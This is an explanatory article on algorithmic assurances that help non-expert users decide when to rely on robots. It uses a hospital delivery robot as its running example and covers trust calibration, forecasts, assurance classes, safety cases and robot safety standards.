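# Algorithmic assurance for robots: evidence of reliability for the people who use them

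## The decision a robot's user has to make

An algorithmic assurance is a programmed part of a robot's operation that helps its user judge when to depend on the robot. It may be a forecast of success before a task begins, or a warning that the task is going wrong. Research on these assurances lies between robotics and human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and focuses mainly on users who are not engineers. Unlike the people who build a robot, these users usually cannot read its code and test logs, but they still have to decide, often many times a day, whether to give it a particular job.

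For example, a hospital robot might have to carry supplies from the pharmacy to a ward within ten minutes. A nurse on the ward, who is not a roboticist, can send the robot and do other work, send it and watch its progress, or take over and carry the supplies by hand. A late delivery would delay a patient's treatment, but carrying the supplies by hand would keep the nurse from other patients.

Hospitals already face this choice. Nurses do a lot of fetching. In *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing*, Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues (2024) counted 1,830 transports by nurses in two rural clinics in Bavaria. In Moscow, six delivery robots started work in two hospitals in March 2026. By July the city credited them with over 2,000 kilometres of travel and nearly 3,000 hours of staff time saved, according to Российская газета's *В стационарах используют роботов на всех этапах оказания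 медпомощи* (2026). *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a robot much like the one in the example. Staff load it with infusions and pick a department on a screen, and it drives there along preprogrammed routes at two metres per second. At that speed it covers 1.2 kilometres in ten minutes, so distance alone should seldom make it late. Lifts, doors and corridors full of visitors are more likely to delay it.

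### What "able to do it" means

A robot's policy is the rule, or trained network, that chooses its next action, such as driving on, waiting or turning back. Its world model describes how the robot and its surroundings change, including, for example, the chance that the lift arrives within a minute of a call. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) write the policy as π(s), which gives an action for each state s, and the world model as P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ given the present state s and the action a. A computer can use the policy and world model together to simulate a delivery before the robot moves.

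The nurse needs to know the robot's competency, which is its ability to do a given task in given conditions to a stated standard. The competency standard is the minimum result that the user or evaluator will accept, in this case arrival within ten minutes. Israelsen and colleagues use the example of an imaginary truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang. The standards they suggest for it include the rate of successful deliveries, the share of doughnuts damaged and the number of complaints about the truck's driving. The choice of standard can determine whether a robot is competent. For example, a robot that nearly always reaches the ward in twelve minutes is competent if the limit is fifteen minutes but not if it is ten.

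Conditions matter as much, and a layperson may find it hard to tell which ones matter. Every designer makes assumptions about the setting, and a robot's competency tends to fall, sometimes drastically, when one of those assumptions fails. Israelsen and colleagues note that their truck could carry bread or medical supplies about as well as doughnuts, because the cargo hardly changes the task. A rule added afterwards, such as always avoiding potholes, could change it a good deal. In the hospital, switching from dressings to saline should make little difference, but a new instruction to keep out of the corridor beside the operating theatres, which seems minor to the nurse, might make a large one.

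### Judging robots as if they were people

Without better evidence, the nurse is likely to judge the robot as people judge a new porter. A porter who can find the ward at three in the morning can find it at three in the afternoon, and can probably find the ward next door. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that reasoning this way about machines misleads people. He told *Scientific American*, in remarks that MIT News reproduced, that seeing a robot perform one thing "fools us into thinking that it has the same general competence as a human".

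Recent tests of robot arms support his view. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) compared several learned policies on the same low-cost arm. The policies succeeded in 70 to 95% of attempts at moving a pen, but in only 0 to 10% of attempts at sorting objects by colour, which few people would expect to be much harder. The best policy overall scored 95% on the first task and 10% on the second. Each figure is based on only 20 attempts, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

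A robot's performance can change even when the task stays the same and only the surroundings differ. In *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025), a widely used policy called π0 picked up and placed vegetables in 26 of 30 trials, but in only 11 of 30 once the experimenters had added distracting objects. The paper's own policy went from 30 successes to 29. Clutter can therefore hurt one robot much more than another, and nobody could tell which by looking at the table. Some disturbances are not visible to a bystander at all. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) includes tests in which a robot's cameras supply contradictory views, and success fell substantially even when the camera on the wrist still had the target in sight. These tests involved robot arms at tables, so the exact numbers will not carry over to carts in corridors, though the unevenness may well.

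Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018) studied how people extend a judgement from one task to the next in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*. They showed 32 people a robot picking up household objects or finding its way around a room, and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale whether it would manage other tasks. On average, ratings for tasks of the same sort differed from the rating for the task just seen by 0.28 points, and ratings for tasks of a different sort differed by 1.78. After watching a success, people also extended their trust more readily to tasks they thought easier. This sensible way to judge a colleague works for a robot only if tasks that look alike to a person also make similar demands on the robot's policy.

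People may not share even this rule. Law, Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz (2024), in *Trust Transfer in Robots between Task Environments*, had people work with a virtual robot on a spaceship and then judge it in a warehouse. Average ratings did not differ significantly between people who had seen it work well, seen it make mistakes or never seen it work. In a later study with 52 people, 12 trusted the robot more on tasks they considered similar to one they had watched, 23 trusted it less, and 17 showed no pattern. Each person judged only four pairs of tasks, so some of these patterns are probably noise, but a strong shared rule should still have been visible.

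Work on chatbots suggests a mechanism. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave an early version of ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems and found no relation between its success and how hard people found each problem. People asked to predict its answers still expected it to fail on the problems that were hard for humans. In a further experiment, participants chose 60 times between a human and the AI for a task, seeing the result after each choice. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, 34% of participants ended up giving it all the work, including the kind that humans did better. When it appeared as a black box, 15% ended up doing so. The groups had just under 60 people each and no robot was involved, but the results may be relevant to hospitals that give their delivery robots names and faces.

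Such misjudgements can make a better machine perform worse. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) scores a system f as the sum over all tasks x of h(x | f) × t(x, f). Here t is 1 if the system succeeds at the task and 0 if it fails, and h is the share of its work that people give to that task, based on what they have seen it do. The paper's example uses arithmetic and calculus, but the same thing can happen with robots. Suppose an old robot can deliver only to the ground floor, and everyone knows it. A new robot can deliver to the ground and third floors but can't get through the lift lobby on the second. A nurse who has seen it reach the third floor will send it to the second. The new robot can do everything the old one could and more, but a larger share of its deliveries fail. Among the language models studied in the paper, the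 mismatch between what people expected and what the models could do grew with model size where mistakes had serious consequences.

### Trust, reliance and their failures

Trust is the nurse's willingness to depend on the robot, given what the nurse believes about it. Reliance is what the nurse does, such as sending the robot, leaving it alone or taking over. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) describe trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and argue that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to set it up or the effort exceeds the benefit.

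Hospital staff can object to a robot for reasons other than doubt that it will arrive. Some nurses in *An Assessment of an Inpatient Robotic Nurse Assistant* found it simpler to take an item to the patient than to load the robot and start it from its dashboard. *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care*, a review, describes a study by Mutlu and Forlizzi in which staff on an internal medicine ward hardly tolerated a delivery robot because it interrupted their work. Staff might also use a robot of doubtful reliability, as when a nurse has four urgent patients and nobody is free to make the delivery. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for watching what people do. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, cite an experiment in which feedback on a system's performance tended to raise users' reported trust, but their behaviour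 did not match it.

The standard names for bad reliance come from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 defined misuse as relying on automation too much and disuse as neglecting or underusing it. They also described abuse, in which designers and managers automate something without due regard for the people who must work with it, but that decision is not the nurse's. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe disuse in paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers and the mills risked losing the benefit.

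Suppose the nurse has watched the robot make the night run in six minutes for a month. On Sunday afternoon, when visitors fill the lifts, the nurse sends it for an antibiotic due in ten minutes, and it takes seventeen. This is misuse because the robot could not make that run dependably at that hour, and it would have been misuse even if the lift had happened to be free. The annoyed nurse then carries everything by hand for the next month, including on night runs, which is disuse. Appropriate reliance means sending the robot when it can do the task to the required standard and not otherwise, which here means at night but not on Sunday afternoons. A middle option is to send the robot and watch it. This makes sense when the nurse could still step in before the ten minutes are up, but following the robot down the corridor uses up the time it was supposed to save.

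It is hard to tell how common disuse is in hospitals. Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, reviewed 40 studies of hospital staff and robots. Two of the studies reported staff who thought the robots unreliable and were uncomfortable using them, but the reviewers had low confidence in that finding. They had high confidence that scepticism and neglect declined as staff became familiar with a robot. Familiarity can therefore correct disuse, but in the example, the familiarity gained over a month of good nights led directly to the mistake on Sunday.

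### A good forecast and a bad decision

How reliable a robot must be depends on what it is delivering, so even an honest probability that it will arrive on time does not settle whether to send it. Let p be that probability, C the loss from carrying the supplies by hand and L the loss from a late delivery. Sending the robot is the better choice when (1 − p) × L is less than C, which means when p exceeds 1 − C/L. If the walk takes a nurse ten minutes and a late delivery wastes fifty in telephone calls and postponed treatment, the robot needs a better than 80% chance of arriving on time. For clean linen, where a late delivery wastes perhaps twelve minutes, 17% is enough. For blood that a surgeon is waiting for, 99% may be too low. This calculation leaves out the option of watching the robot.

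A forecast is calibrated if the stated probability matches how often the event happens, so about 80% of the runs with a forecast of 80% arrive on time. Calibration is useful, but one calibrated forecast can lead to better decisions than another. Suppose a robot makes 100 runs, and 49 of the 50 at night arrive on time, but only 36 of the 50 in visiting hours do. If the robot forecasts 85% for every run, it is perfectly calibrated, since 85 of the 100 arrive on time. A nurse who applies the 80% threshold will send it every time, get 15 late deliveries and lose 750 minutes. If the robot instead forecasts 98% at night and 72% in visiting hours, it is still calibrated, but the nurse will send it at night, walk during visiting hours and lose 550 minutes in all.

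Even the better forecast helps only if the nurse uses it well. The nurse may read 72% as "it will probably make it" and send the robot anyway. Or one late run after a forecast of 98% may persuade the nurse that the numbers are worthless, although such a forecast means that about one run in fifty will be late. In both cases the forecasts are calibrated, but the nurse relies on them badly. Experiments are needed to find out whether people use such forecasts well.

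The word "calibration" causes some confusion here because writers on automation also apply it to the user. For Lee and See, trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do; overtrust exceeds the machine's capabilities and distrust falls short of them. Trust has poor resolution, in their terms, when it hardly changes despite large changes in capability. A nurse who trusts the robot equally at midnight and on Sunday afternoon has this problem, even if that level of trust suits the robot's average performance. It is clearer to use "calibrated" only for forecasts and "appropriate reliance" for the nurse.

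Four kinds of evidence could help the nurse decide. A certificate or safety argument, which engineers prepare before the robot enters service, addresses whether the robot meets its specification in the conditions its makers planned for. A record of past runs shows how often the robot has arrived on time, and in what circumstances. The robot's own forecast for this delivery estimates how likely it is to reach this ward within ten minutes if it leaves now. Once the robot has set off, live warnings can help the nurse judge whether the run is still going as expected or somebody should step in.

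## What an algorithmic assurance is and where the idea came from

In robotics, the term "algorithmic assurance" takes its usual meaning from a survey by Israelsen and Ahmed, two engineers at the University of Colorado Boulder. They posted it as a preprint in November 2017 and published it in *ACM Computing Surveys* in January 2019. A few months before the preprint, Israelsen (2017), in *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right*, had covered much of the same material alone. The titles of the survey and the earlier paper both quote HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, trying to calm an astronaut after killing the rest of his crew. In 2018, Gopakumar and colleagues used the term differently, for a way of testing algorithms by Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new test based on earlier results.

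### From assurance to reliance

Israelsen and Ahmed came to the subject through unmanned vehicles. In their main example, a driverless vehicle leads a small convoy through a network of roads while a hostile pursuer hunts for it. Roadside sensors cover only parts of the network and sometimes raise false alarms. The vehicle can take a slow route that first reveals where the pursuer is, or it can head for the exit and risk running into the pursuer. A human supervisor, who doesn't know in detail how the vehicle plans, can approve its route, reject it or pass on information about the pursuer from other sources.

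The survey describes the interaction between vehicle and supervisor as a cycle. The vehicle provides an assurance, such as its estimated chance of escape or a report of unexpected sensor readings, which raises or lowers the supervisor's trust. The supervisor then acts on that trust, perhaps by approving the route or taking over the driving, and the vehicle's next moves give the supervisor more evidence. Israelsen and Ahmed call the supervisor's actions "trust-related behaviours", which amount to reliance.

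Their diagram has no direct arrow from assurance to reliance. Israelsen left it out deliberately, because an assurance can change what people believe but cannot force them to act on it. A robot that locked the pharmacy cupboard until a nurse agreed to send it would change reliance by force, without giving an assurance.

Following an argument by Miller about delegation, Israelsen and Ahmed argue that the best assurance tells users whether the robot can do the job as intended, rather than giving them a full view of its workings. People hand a job to a machine to be rid of it, and a user who has to study how the machine reasons has not been relieved of much. How the robot plans a path past the lifts matters to the nurse only so far as it affects whether the supplies arrive in time.

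Trust has several parts, and an assurance may affect only one of them. Israelsen and Ahmed adapted a scheme by McKnight and Chervany, who combined research on trust from several disciplines. One part is a general disposition to trust, which develops from childhood and which a single delivery robot is unlikely to change. Israelsen and Ahmed's survey concentrates on beliefs that a robot is more likely to affect, such as the beliefs that it is competent and predictable and that the situation is normal. *Toward Transparent Communication of Machine Self-Confidence for Uncertain Decision-Making* (McGinley and Ahmed, 2020) likewise treats a person's willingness to depend on a robot as partly a result of these beliefs.

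In the hospital, the nurse thinks the robot is competent if they expect it to arrive in time. It is predictable if the nurse knows what it will do when the lift is full, such as wait for the next one. The situation is normal if there is nothing unusual today, such as a fire drill or a closed corridor, that makes past experience a poor guide. The nurse can hold one of these beliefs without the others. Israelsen cites an experiment by Muir and Moray with a simulated pasteurising plant, in which operators learned to trust an unreliable system as long as it was consistent. The experiment had only six participants, but the behaviour is reasonable, since a robot that always takes fourteen minutes is too slow for an urgent antibiotic but quite easy to plan around for everything else.

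### Hard and soft assurance

Engineers already used the word "assurance" in verification and validation, the discipline of checking that a system does what its makers intended. There it means structured evidence that the system meets its specification. Israelsen and Ahmed call this hard assurance. It is used mainly for certification, and users often cannot relate it to the decision they face. Soft assurance is meant to influence the user's trust and behaviour, and in the rest of their survey, "assurance" means soft assurance.

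"Hard" and "soft" describe an assurance's audience and purpose, not its strength. A soft assurance may be a precise, well-tested probability, while a hard one may be a flawless proof about a specification that omits the visitors in the corridor.

The same work can sometimes serve both audiences. Raman and colleagues, whose work the survey cites, wanted a hospital robot to take instructions in structured English, such as "Go to the kitchen". Their software translates the instructions into formal logic. If the robot can carry them all out, the software builds a controller that is guaranteed to do so. If it cannot, the software gives the user an explanation of which instructions are the problem. The guarantee is hard assurance, and a nurse could act on the explanation, though Israelsen notes that it comes only when the robot cannot comply. Israelsen and colleagues later called formal analysis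 and a robot's assessment of its own competency complementary "stool legs", because in their view users need both.

Comparing robots with human workers helps explain the interest in soft assurance. University of Colorado Boulder's *User-Adaptive Assurances for Enhancing Trust*, which describes a related project, contrasts certifying machines with licensing people. A person may operate a complex machine after a fairly brief assessment, because testing anyone in every possible situation would cost too much and examiners already have some trust in human operators. Robots have not earned that trust, so if testers cannot examine a robot in every situation either, much depends on what its user can find out at the time of use.

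### Earlier versions of the idea

Israelsen and Ahmed tentatively trace the term to Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council. Sheridan and Hennessy define supervisory control as the human work of starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically, such as those in an oil refinery. According to Israelsen, they wanted operators to have an accurate picture of the control system but offered no concrete way to provide it. They also proposed basing the displays on the designer's trust in each part of the system, and he thinks they overlooked what the operator needed to see.

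Muir's work on decision aids dealt more directly with the operator. She suggested giving people data on how well an aid performed a particular task and a summary of its reliability over time. They would also need to know what the aid was for and what counted as acceptable performance. Israelsen criticizes her for naming kinds of assurance without explaining how to build them and without testing them.

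The idea also draws on research into online shopping. Corritore and colleagues wrote about "trust cues", properties of a website that affect how far customers trust the seller, and McKnight and Chervany about "web vendor interventions". These resemble assurances, but shops and hospitals have different interests. A shop gains when a cue brings in customers, and has little reason to display one that sends them away. A good delivery robot's assurances should sometimes discourage the nurse from sending it, as on some Sunday afternoons.

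Lee and See wrote of "display characteristics", the means by which an automated system conveys information to its operator. Then in 2015 Lillard and colleagues formally defined "assurance" for autonomous systems. Israelsen says that their work provides much of the foundation for his own, though they used less of McKnight and Chervany's scheme than he did. Lillard's co-authors also ran the Colorado project on user-adaptive assurances. The University of Colorado Boulder's description of the project uses "assurance" to mean feedback from machine to user, and gives the aim as designing the exchange "to foster user trust". The later survey has the more demanding aim that people use the machine appropriately.

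### The trust annunciator panel

An annunciator panel is a bank of lights in a cockpit or control room that warns of faults. In 2015 Hutchins and colleagues proposed a "trust annunciator panel" for autonomous vehicles. They observed that every component has what they called competency boundaries. A GPS receiver works well under an open sky but very badly in a tunnel. Their panel had indicators for the level of uncertainty in the sensors and in the planning algorithm, and showed how each was likely to affect the quality of the output and the mission. An operator who knew nothing about satellite navigation could see that the vehicle's position was uncertain and whether this mattered for the job.

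Israelsen and colleagues credit Hutchins and colleagues with coining the term "machine self-confidence", although experts, not the machine, chose the confidence values, using a rating scale like those in questionnaires. According to *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022), the experts had to do this in advance for every scenario the system might meet.

That is manageable for a GPS receiver that is either inside a tunnel or outside it. But a hospital robot might be affected by ten conditions, such as the time of day, the state of the lifts and the weight of the load. If each had three levels, the experts would face 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations. Rating each condition separately and adding up the results would be less work, but it would miss how conditions interact. For example, a full lift may decide the outcome of a delivery to the sixth floor but hardly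 matters if the delivery is to the same floor.

Israelsen objected that the ratings had no formal foundation and would not extend to other kinds of work. The Colorado group kept the idea of self-confidence and replaced the experts' ratings with values computed from the robot's own models of the task. But of the three proposals for machine confidence that Israelsen compared in 2017, the panel was the only one whose designers had considered exactly how to show the result to a person.

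### Seven classes of assurance

Israelsen and Ahmed sort assurances by how much the robot's own work depends on them. Removing an integral assurance would make the robot do its job differently or worse, while removing a supplemental one would not affect how it does its job. They identify seven classes along the continuum between these extremes. The examples below are all from their survey.

| Class, from most to least integral | How the user gets the evidence | Example |
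|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | The robot pursues what the user wants, and its conduct shows it | A vehicle learns to estimate its risk of collision and slows down where the risk is high |
| Interpretable models | The user can read the rules that the robot actually follows | After an unexpected turn, the supervisor looks up the decision tree behind it |
| Human-like behaviour | The robot uses gestures, speech or manners familiar from people | A vehicle makes a movement towards a road it cannot use before taking another |
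| User interaction | Robot and user share the work | An assembly robot detects a failure and asks a person for help |
| Self-assessment | The robot estimates its own limits | Before setting out, a vehicle rates how well its planner will cope with an unfamiliar road network |
| Information visualization | Software turns the robot's data into something easy to see | A robot projects its intended path onto the floor |
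| User assessment | The user draws conclusions from raw readings or from past results | The speedometer shows a high speed but the vehicle is not moving, so its wheels are probably spinning |

Where an assurance falls on this scale matters most to designers, who have to plan for an integral assurance early but can add a supplemental one as an afterthought. A hospital that already owns its robots could probably get a screen listing recent delivery times, but not new goals for the planner. Israelsen and Ahmed expect integral assurances to affect users more dependably, because supplemental ones depend more on the person who sees them.

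User assessment relies most on the users themselves. They argue that it works only if users can form a good enough picture of the robot on their own, have similar enough abilities and experience, are not misled by other compelling information, and do not let common biases distort their judgement over time. A trained military crew may meet these conditions, but buyers of a mass-market product probably will not. A hospital ward that depends on temporary staff has reason to worry that their abilities and experience vary too much.

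The table does not rank its entries by how much the user learns. A list of the last fifty delivery times, near the bottom, may be more useful to the nurse than a robot that has the right goals but needs a lift that is out of service. The boundaries between the categories are also not sharp. If a robot chooses its actions with a decision tree that the user can read, its model is interpretable. If it uses a neural network and other software produces a simplified explanation afterwards, Israelsen and Ahmed place the explanation under self-assessment and warn that it may not describe the process that led to the action. The trust annunciator panel displays a form of machine self-confidence, but their survey lists it under visualization.

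Warnings during a task are even harder to classify. Israelsen and Ahmed discuss software that detects when a job has moved too far from the robot's training, so that the robot can decline it. They put this under value alignment, at the integral end. If the same detector only lit a lamp at the nurses' station, the lamp would give the same information at the same moments, but it would be supplemental because it wouldn't change how the robot drives.

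### Other ways of dividing them

A component assurance concerns one capability of the robot, such as its planning, and a composite assurance combines several component assurances. Early in their survey, Israelsen and Ahmed also require a component assurance to affect only one dimension of trust, but later they allow it to affect several. The later definition is more practical, because a single forecast could easily change a nurse's beliefs about both the robot's competence and whether the day is normal.

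Their main example of a composite is an early form of machine self-confidence by Matthew Aitken. It had five parts, including the quality of the planner, the validity of the robot's model and its past performance. These were combined into a single score from −1 (complete lack of confidence) to 1 (complete confidence), with 0 meaning total uncertainty. When the survey appeared, there were methods for calculating only two of the five parts. A busy nurse can read one number more quickly than five, but a single number doesn't show why the score is low. The nurse can wait half an hour if the lift is crowded, but waiting will not help if the robot's map is outdated. Israelsen and Ahmed leave open whether a composite affects users as much as its parts would together.

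A telling assurance is the same for every user, while a tutoring assurance adapts to the individual and helps that person learn, over time, when to trust the robot. A tutoring robot might give a new nurse a fuller explanation and an experienced one a single number, or step in when a nurse keeps sending it out at bad times. It would have to observe how the nurse responds and adjust. Israelsen and Ahmed knew of no research that had tutored users in this way, nor of any machine that adapted its assurances based on their observed effect on people's trust.

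Designers create explicit assurances on purpose, while implicit assurances are side effects of other decisions that users respond to anyway. Israelsen's example is HAL's red eye, a sensor the designers might have picked because it was cheap but the crew might find sinister. Similarly, a delivery robot with worn tyres may look unsafe even to a nurse who has just read an excellent forecast on its screen.

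Timing can have the same effect. Wu and colleagues had people play a game in which they entrusted coins to another player. Participants risked more coins with an opponent they took for an AI than with one they took for a human, although both were programs. The supposed human waited a varying time before each move, and its opening prompts suggested that another person was joining the game. Wu and colleagues thought participants might have risked more with the supposed AI because they believed a machine has no feelings and behaves more predictably.

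Leaving information out can also be an implicit assurance. Israelsen points out that when a robot gives no measure of its uncertainty, the user may conclude that it is perfectly confident. A designer who omits a doubtful forecast to avoid misleading users may therefore mislead them anyway.

### Persuading without informing

The survey by Israelsen and Ahmed gives two conflicting definitions of assurance. The abstract describes programmed components "expressly designed to calibrate user trust", which means bringing trust into line with what the machine can do. In the body, an assurance is any property or behaviour of the machine that can raise or lower trust. Worn tyres fit only the second definition. So do HAL's promise that everything will be all right and a sticker reading "trust me", which Israelsen mentions as an assurance, though probably a weak one.

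Human-like manners are a more serious difficulty because the survey treats them as a separate class of assurance. One of its examples is Duplex, a program that Google demonstrated in 2018 by having it phone a business to make a reservation. Duplex paused and said "um", and the person who answered did not notice that the caller was a machine. The hesitations may have made the caller easier to trust, but they would have sounded the same whether or not Duplex was booking the right day.

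Szafir and colleagues, cited in the same part of the survey, fitted small flying robots with pairs of fake eyes that shifted with the direction of flight. People nearby could use the eyes to judge where the robot was going.

The eyes are informative because they change with something the observer needs to know. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, makes this precise. The odds that the robot will be on time after a signal equal the odds before the signal multiplied by a ratio. This ratio is the probability of the signal on runs that are on time divided by its probability on late runs. If a robot makes 85% of its deliveries on time and greets the nurse cheerfully before every run, the greeting is certain in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the chance of an on-time delivery remains 85%.

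Suppose the robot has a warning light that comes on before 60% of late runs and 10% of punctual ones. The chance of arriving on time falls to about 49% when the light is on and rises to about 93% when it is off. In the earlier example, the robot is worth sending only if that chance is above 80%, so the nurse should walk when the light is on. The greeting can make the nurse feel better about the robot, but it gives no reason to decide differently.

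A friendly manner can still help a robot convey information. An assurance has no effect unless the user notices it, and a busy nurse may hear a voice sooner than read a figure on a screen. A friendly voice announcing that the lifts are full can both get the nurse's attention and explain the problem. Friendliness is dangerous when it comes without information. The survey compares assurances to "trust repair", in which a machine tries to win back trust after losing it, for instance by communicating more as a person would. If a robot apologises charmingly for Sunday's late antibiotic but nothing about the lifts has changed, the apology makes another late delivery more likely, because the nurse is readier to send the robot the next Sunday.

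Israelsen and Ahmed want people to use machines appropriately, without misuse, disuse or abuse, rather than simply trust them more. An assurance can therefore succeed by lowering trust at the right moment. Other researchers aim to adjust trust itself, which Israelsen calls a "critical oversight" because trust may not match what people do. Israelsen and colleagues later made a related distinction when discussing an experiment with a delivery robot. They separated expectations that fit the robot's actual abilities from a superficial rise in trust that comes merely from having assurances on the screen.

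This reply gives assurances the right aim, but it does not fix the broader definition, because a signal with no information about the robot's reliability can still produce appropriate behaviour by luck. Suppose the nurse is still carrying everything by hand after the bad Sunday, and a cheerful recorded voice persuades the nurse to use the robot again at night, when it is dependable. The nurse now relies on the robot more appropriately, and a trial limited to night runs would count the voice as a success. On Sunday afternoon, however, the same voice would encourage the nurse to send the robot into the crowd at the lifts. A fair trial of an assurance therefore has to include some jobs that the robot should not be given.

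## Certificates, standards and safety arguments

Before a delivery robot reaches a hospital, its makers have usually produced much evidence about it that nurses won't read. Most of this is hard assurance, which is meant for engineers and certifiers. It comes in three main forms: conformity with a standard, formal proofs about a model of the robot, and safety cases, which argue that the robot is acceptably safe for a particular use.

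### What each form establishes

A standard is a published list of requirements. To establish that a robot conforms, someone checks it against the list, for instance by measuring how quickly it stops, testing the emergency button and reading the manual. A robot can pass and still be unsafe if the requirements are weak or incomplete. For example, a standard for warehouses, where everyone on the floor has had training, might not cover toddlers sitting in corridors.

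For a formal proof, engineers write a specification in logic and a mathematical model of the robot, and software checks that every possible behaviour of the model satisfies the specification. A proof can establish that the robot will never enter the operating-theatre corridor, which watching it stay out for a month cannot, but the proof holds only for the model.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) illustrates the logic with a robot that has to visit a kitchen and then a fridge. For the hospital robot, let p mean "at the pharmacy", let w mean "at the ward", and let F mean "now or at some later time". The formula F(p ∧ F w) requires the robot to be at the pharmacy at some point, and at the ward then or later. It sets an order but no time limit, so a robot that reaches the ward days later satisfies it. So does a robot that leaves the antibiotic behind. Engineers can add the cargo and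 a ten-minute limit in a richer logic, but their model must then include the longest possible wait for the lift, and nobody knows that figure for a Sunday afternoon.

As Quartey puts it, such a plan is correct relative to its specification, its model of what actions do, and its grounding, which links symbols such as w to real places. Such correctness does not guarantee that the specification expresses what the user wanted or that the real robot behaves like the model.

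The same limit applies to simple physics. Suppose a robot travels at 2 metres per second, takes 0.3 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It travels 0.6 metres while reacting and another metre while braking, so it stops within 1.6 metres. If its scanner detects everything up to 2 metres ahead, engineers can prove that the modelled robot never hits a stationary obstacle. On a freshly mopped floor that halves the braking, the real robot needs 2.6 metres to stop, which is more than the scanner's range. The proof is still valid for the model, but it doesn't apply to the robot on that floor because the model's braking rate is too high.

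A safety case consists of a claim that the system is acceptably safe, the operating conditions in which the claim holds, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree in goal structuring notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Rectangles hold the claims, which the notation calls goals. Parallelograms hold the strategies for splitting a large goal into smaller ones, circles hold the evidence, and boxes with rounded ends hold context such as the operating conditions. A diamond marks a goal that still lacks support.

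A small safety case for the hospital robot might start with the claim that the robot, running a particular software version, is acceptably safe when carrying closed containers of up to 40 kilograms from the pharmacy to six named wards with visitors present. The strategy is to deal with each known hazard in turn.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| It stops before hitting a person who is standing in its path | Proof for the braking model, and braking tests with a full load | Dry floor, clean scanner |
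| If it does touch someone, it causes no injury | Measurements of contact force on a dummy | Load of 40 kilograms or less |
| It does not block an escape route in a fire | Drills in which the alarm sends it to a parking bay | Alarm link working |
| It stays safe if the wireless network fails | None yet (a diamond in the drawing) | Not yet known |

Anyone who can read the table can challenge the argument. A ward sister might point out that children will try to ride on the robot, a hazard missing from the list. Another weakness is that the braking and contact claims both assume a load of 40 kilograms, so they are not fully independent layers of protection. If someone puts 60 kilograms on the robot, it will probably brake less well and hit harder. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey that proposes a framework for robots with learned behaviour, warns against pooling evidence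 without checking for such shared causes of failure.

### Standards and law at the end of 2026

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes separate standards for different kinds of robot. Its standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has two parts. ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers the robot itself, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers complete applications, from installation to decommissioning. Neither suits the delivery robot, since the first excludes healthcare robots and service robots that the public can approach.

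The delivery robot more likely falls under ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. By June 2026 its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached the final draft. The replacement covers personal and commercial service robots, including their physical contact with people, but not medical applications. That exclusion probably doesn't apply to a cart that only carries supplies, though a hospital would be wise to ask the manufacturer which standard it used. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher, objects that the revision deals with hazards and risk assessment but sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together.

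A cart stands still when its power is cut, but a humanoid robot balancing on two legs may fall on someone. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* is meant to address this risk, but in June 2026 it was still a committee draft. According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, work on it began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would end in mid-2028. The standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access. For other settings, the draft refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482.

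China is planning a broader set of standards. A draft guideline calls for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028 and includes methods for grading what a robot can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). On 2 December 2026 the industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for nine mandatory standards, including ones on electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethics. The ethics standard would require a humanoid to signal that it is a robot the whole time it is switched on, according to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026). The signal would give people nearby accurate information during use, but not about how well the robot works.

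*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets EU health and safety requirements for machines, including robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, dealers may continue to sell machines that reached the market under the old directive before that date. The CE marking is the manufacturer's own indication that a machine conforms to the applicable law. Categories of machine with a serious inherent risk must go through specific assessment procedures.

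The rules for machines that use AI are less settled. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines out of the EU's AI Act and into the Machinery Regulation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them. The regulation's existing safety requirements apply in the meantime.

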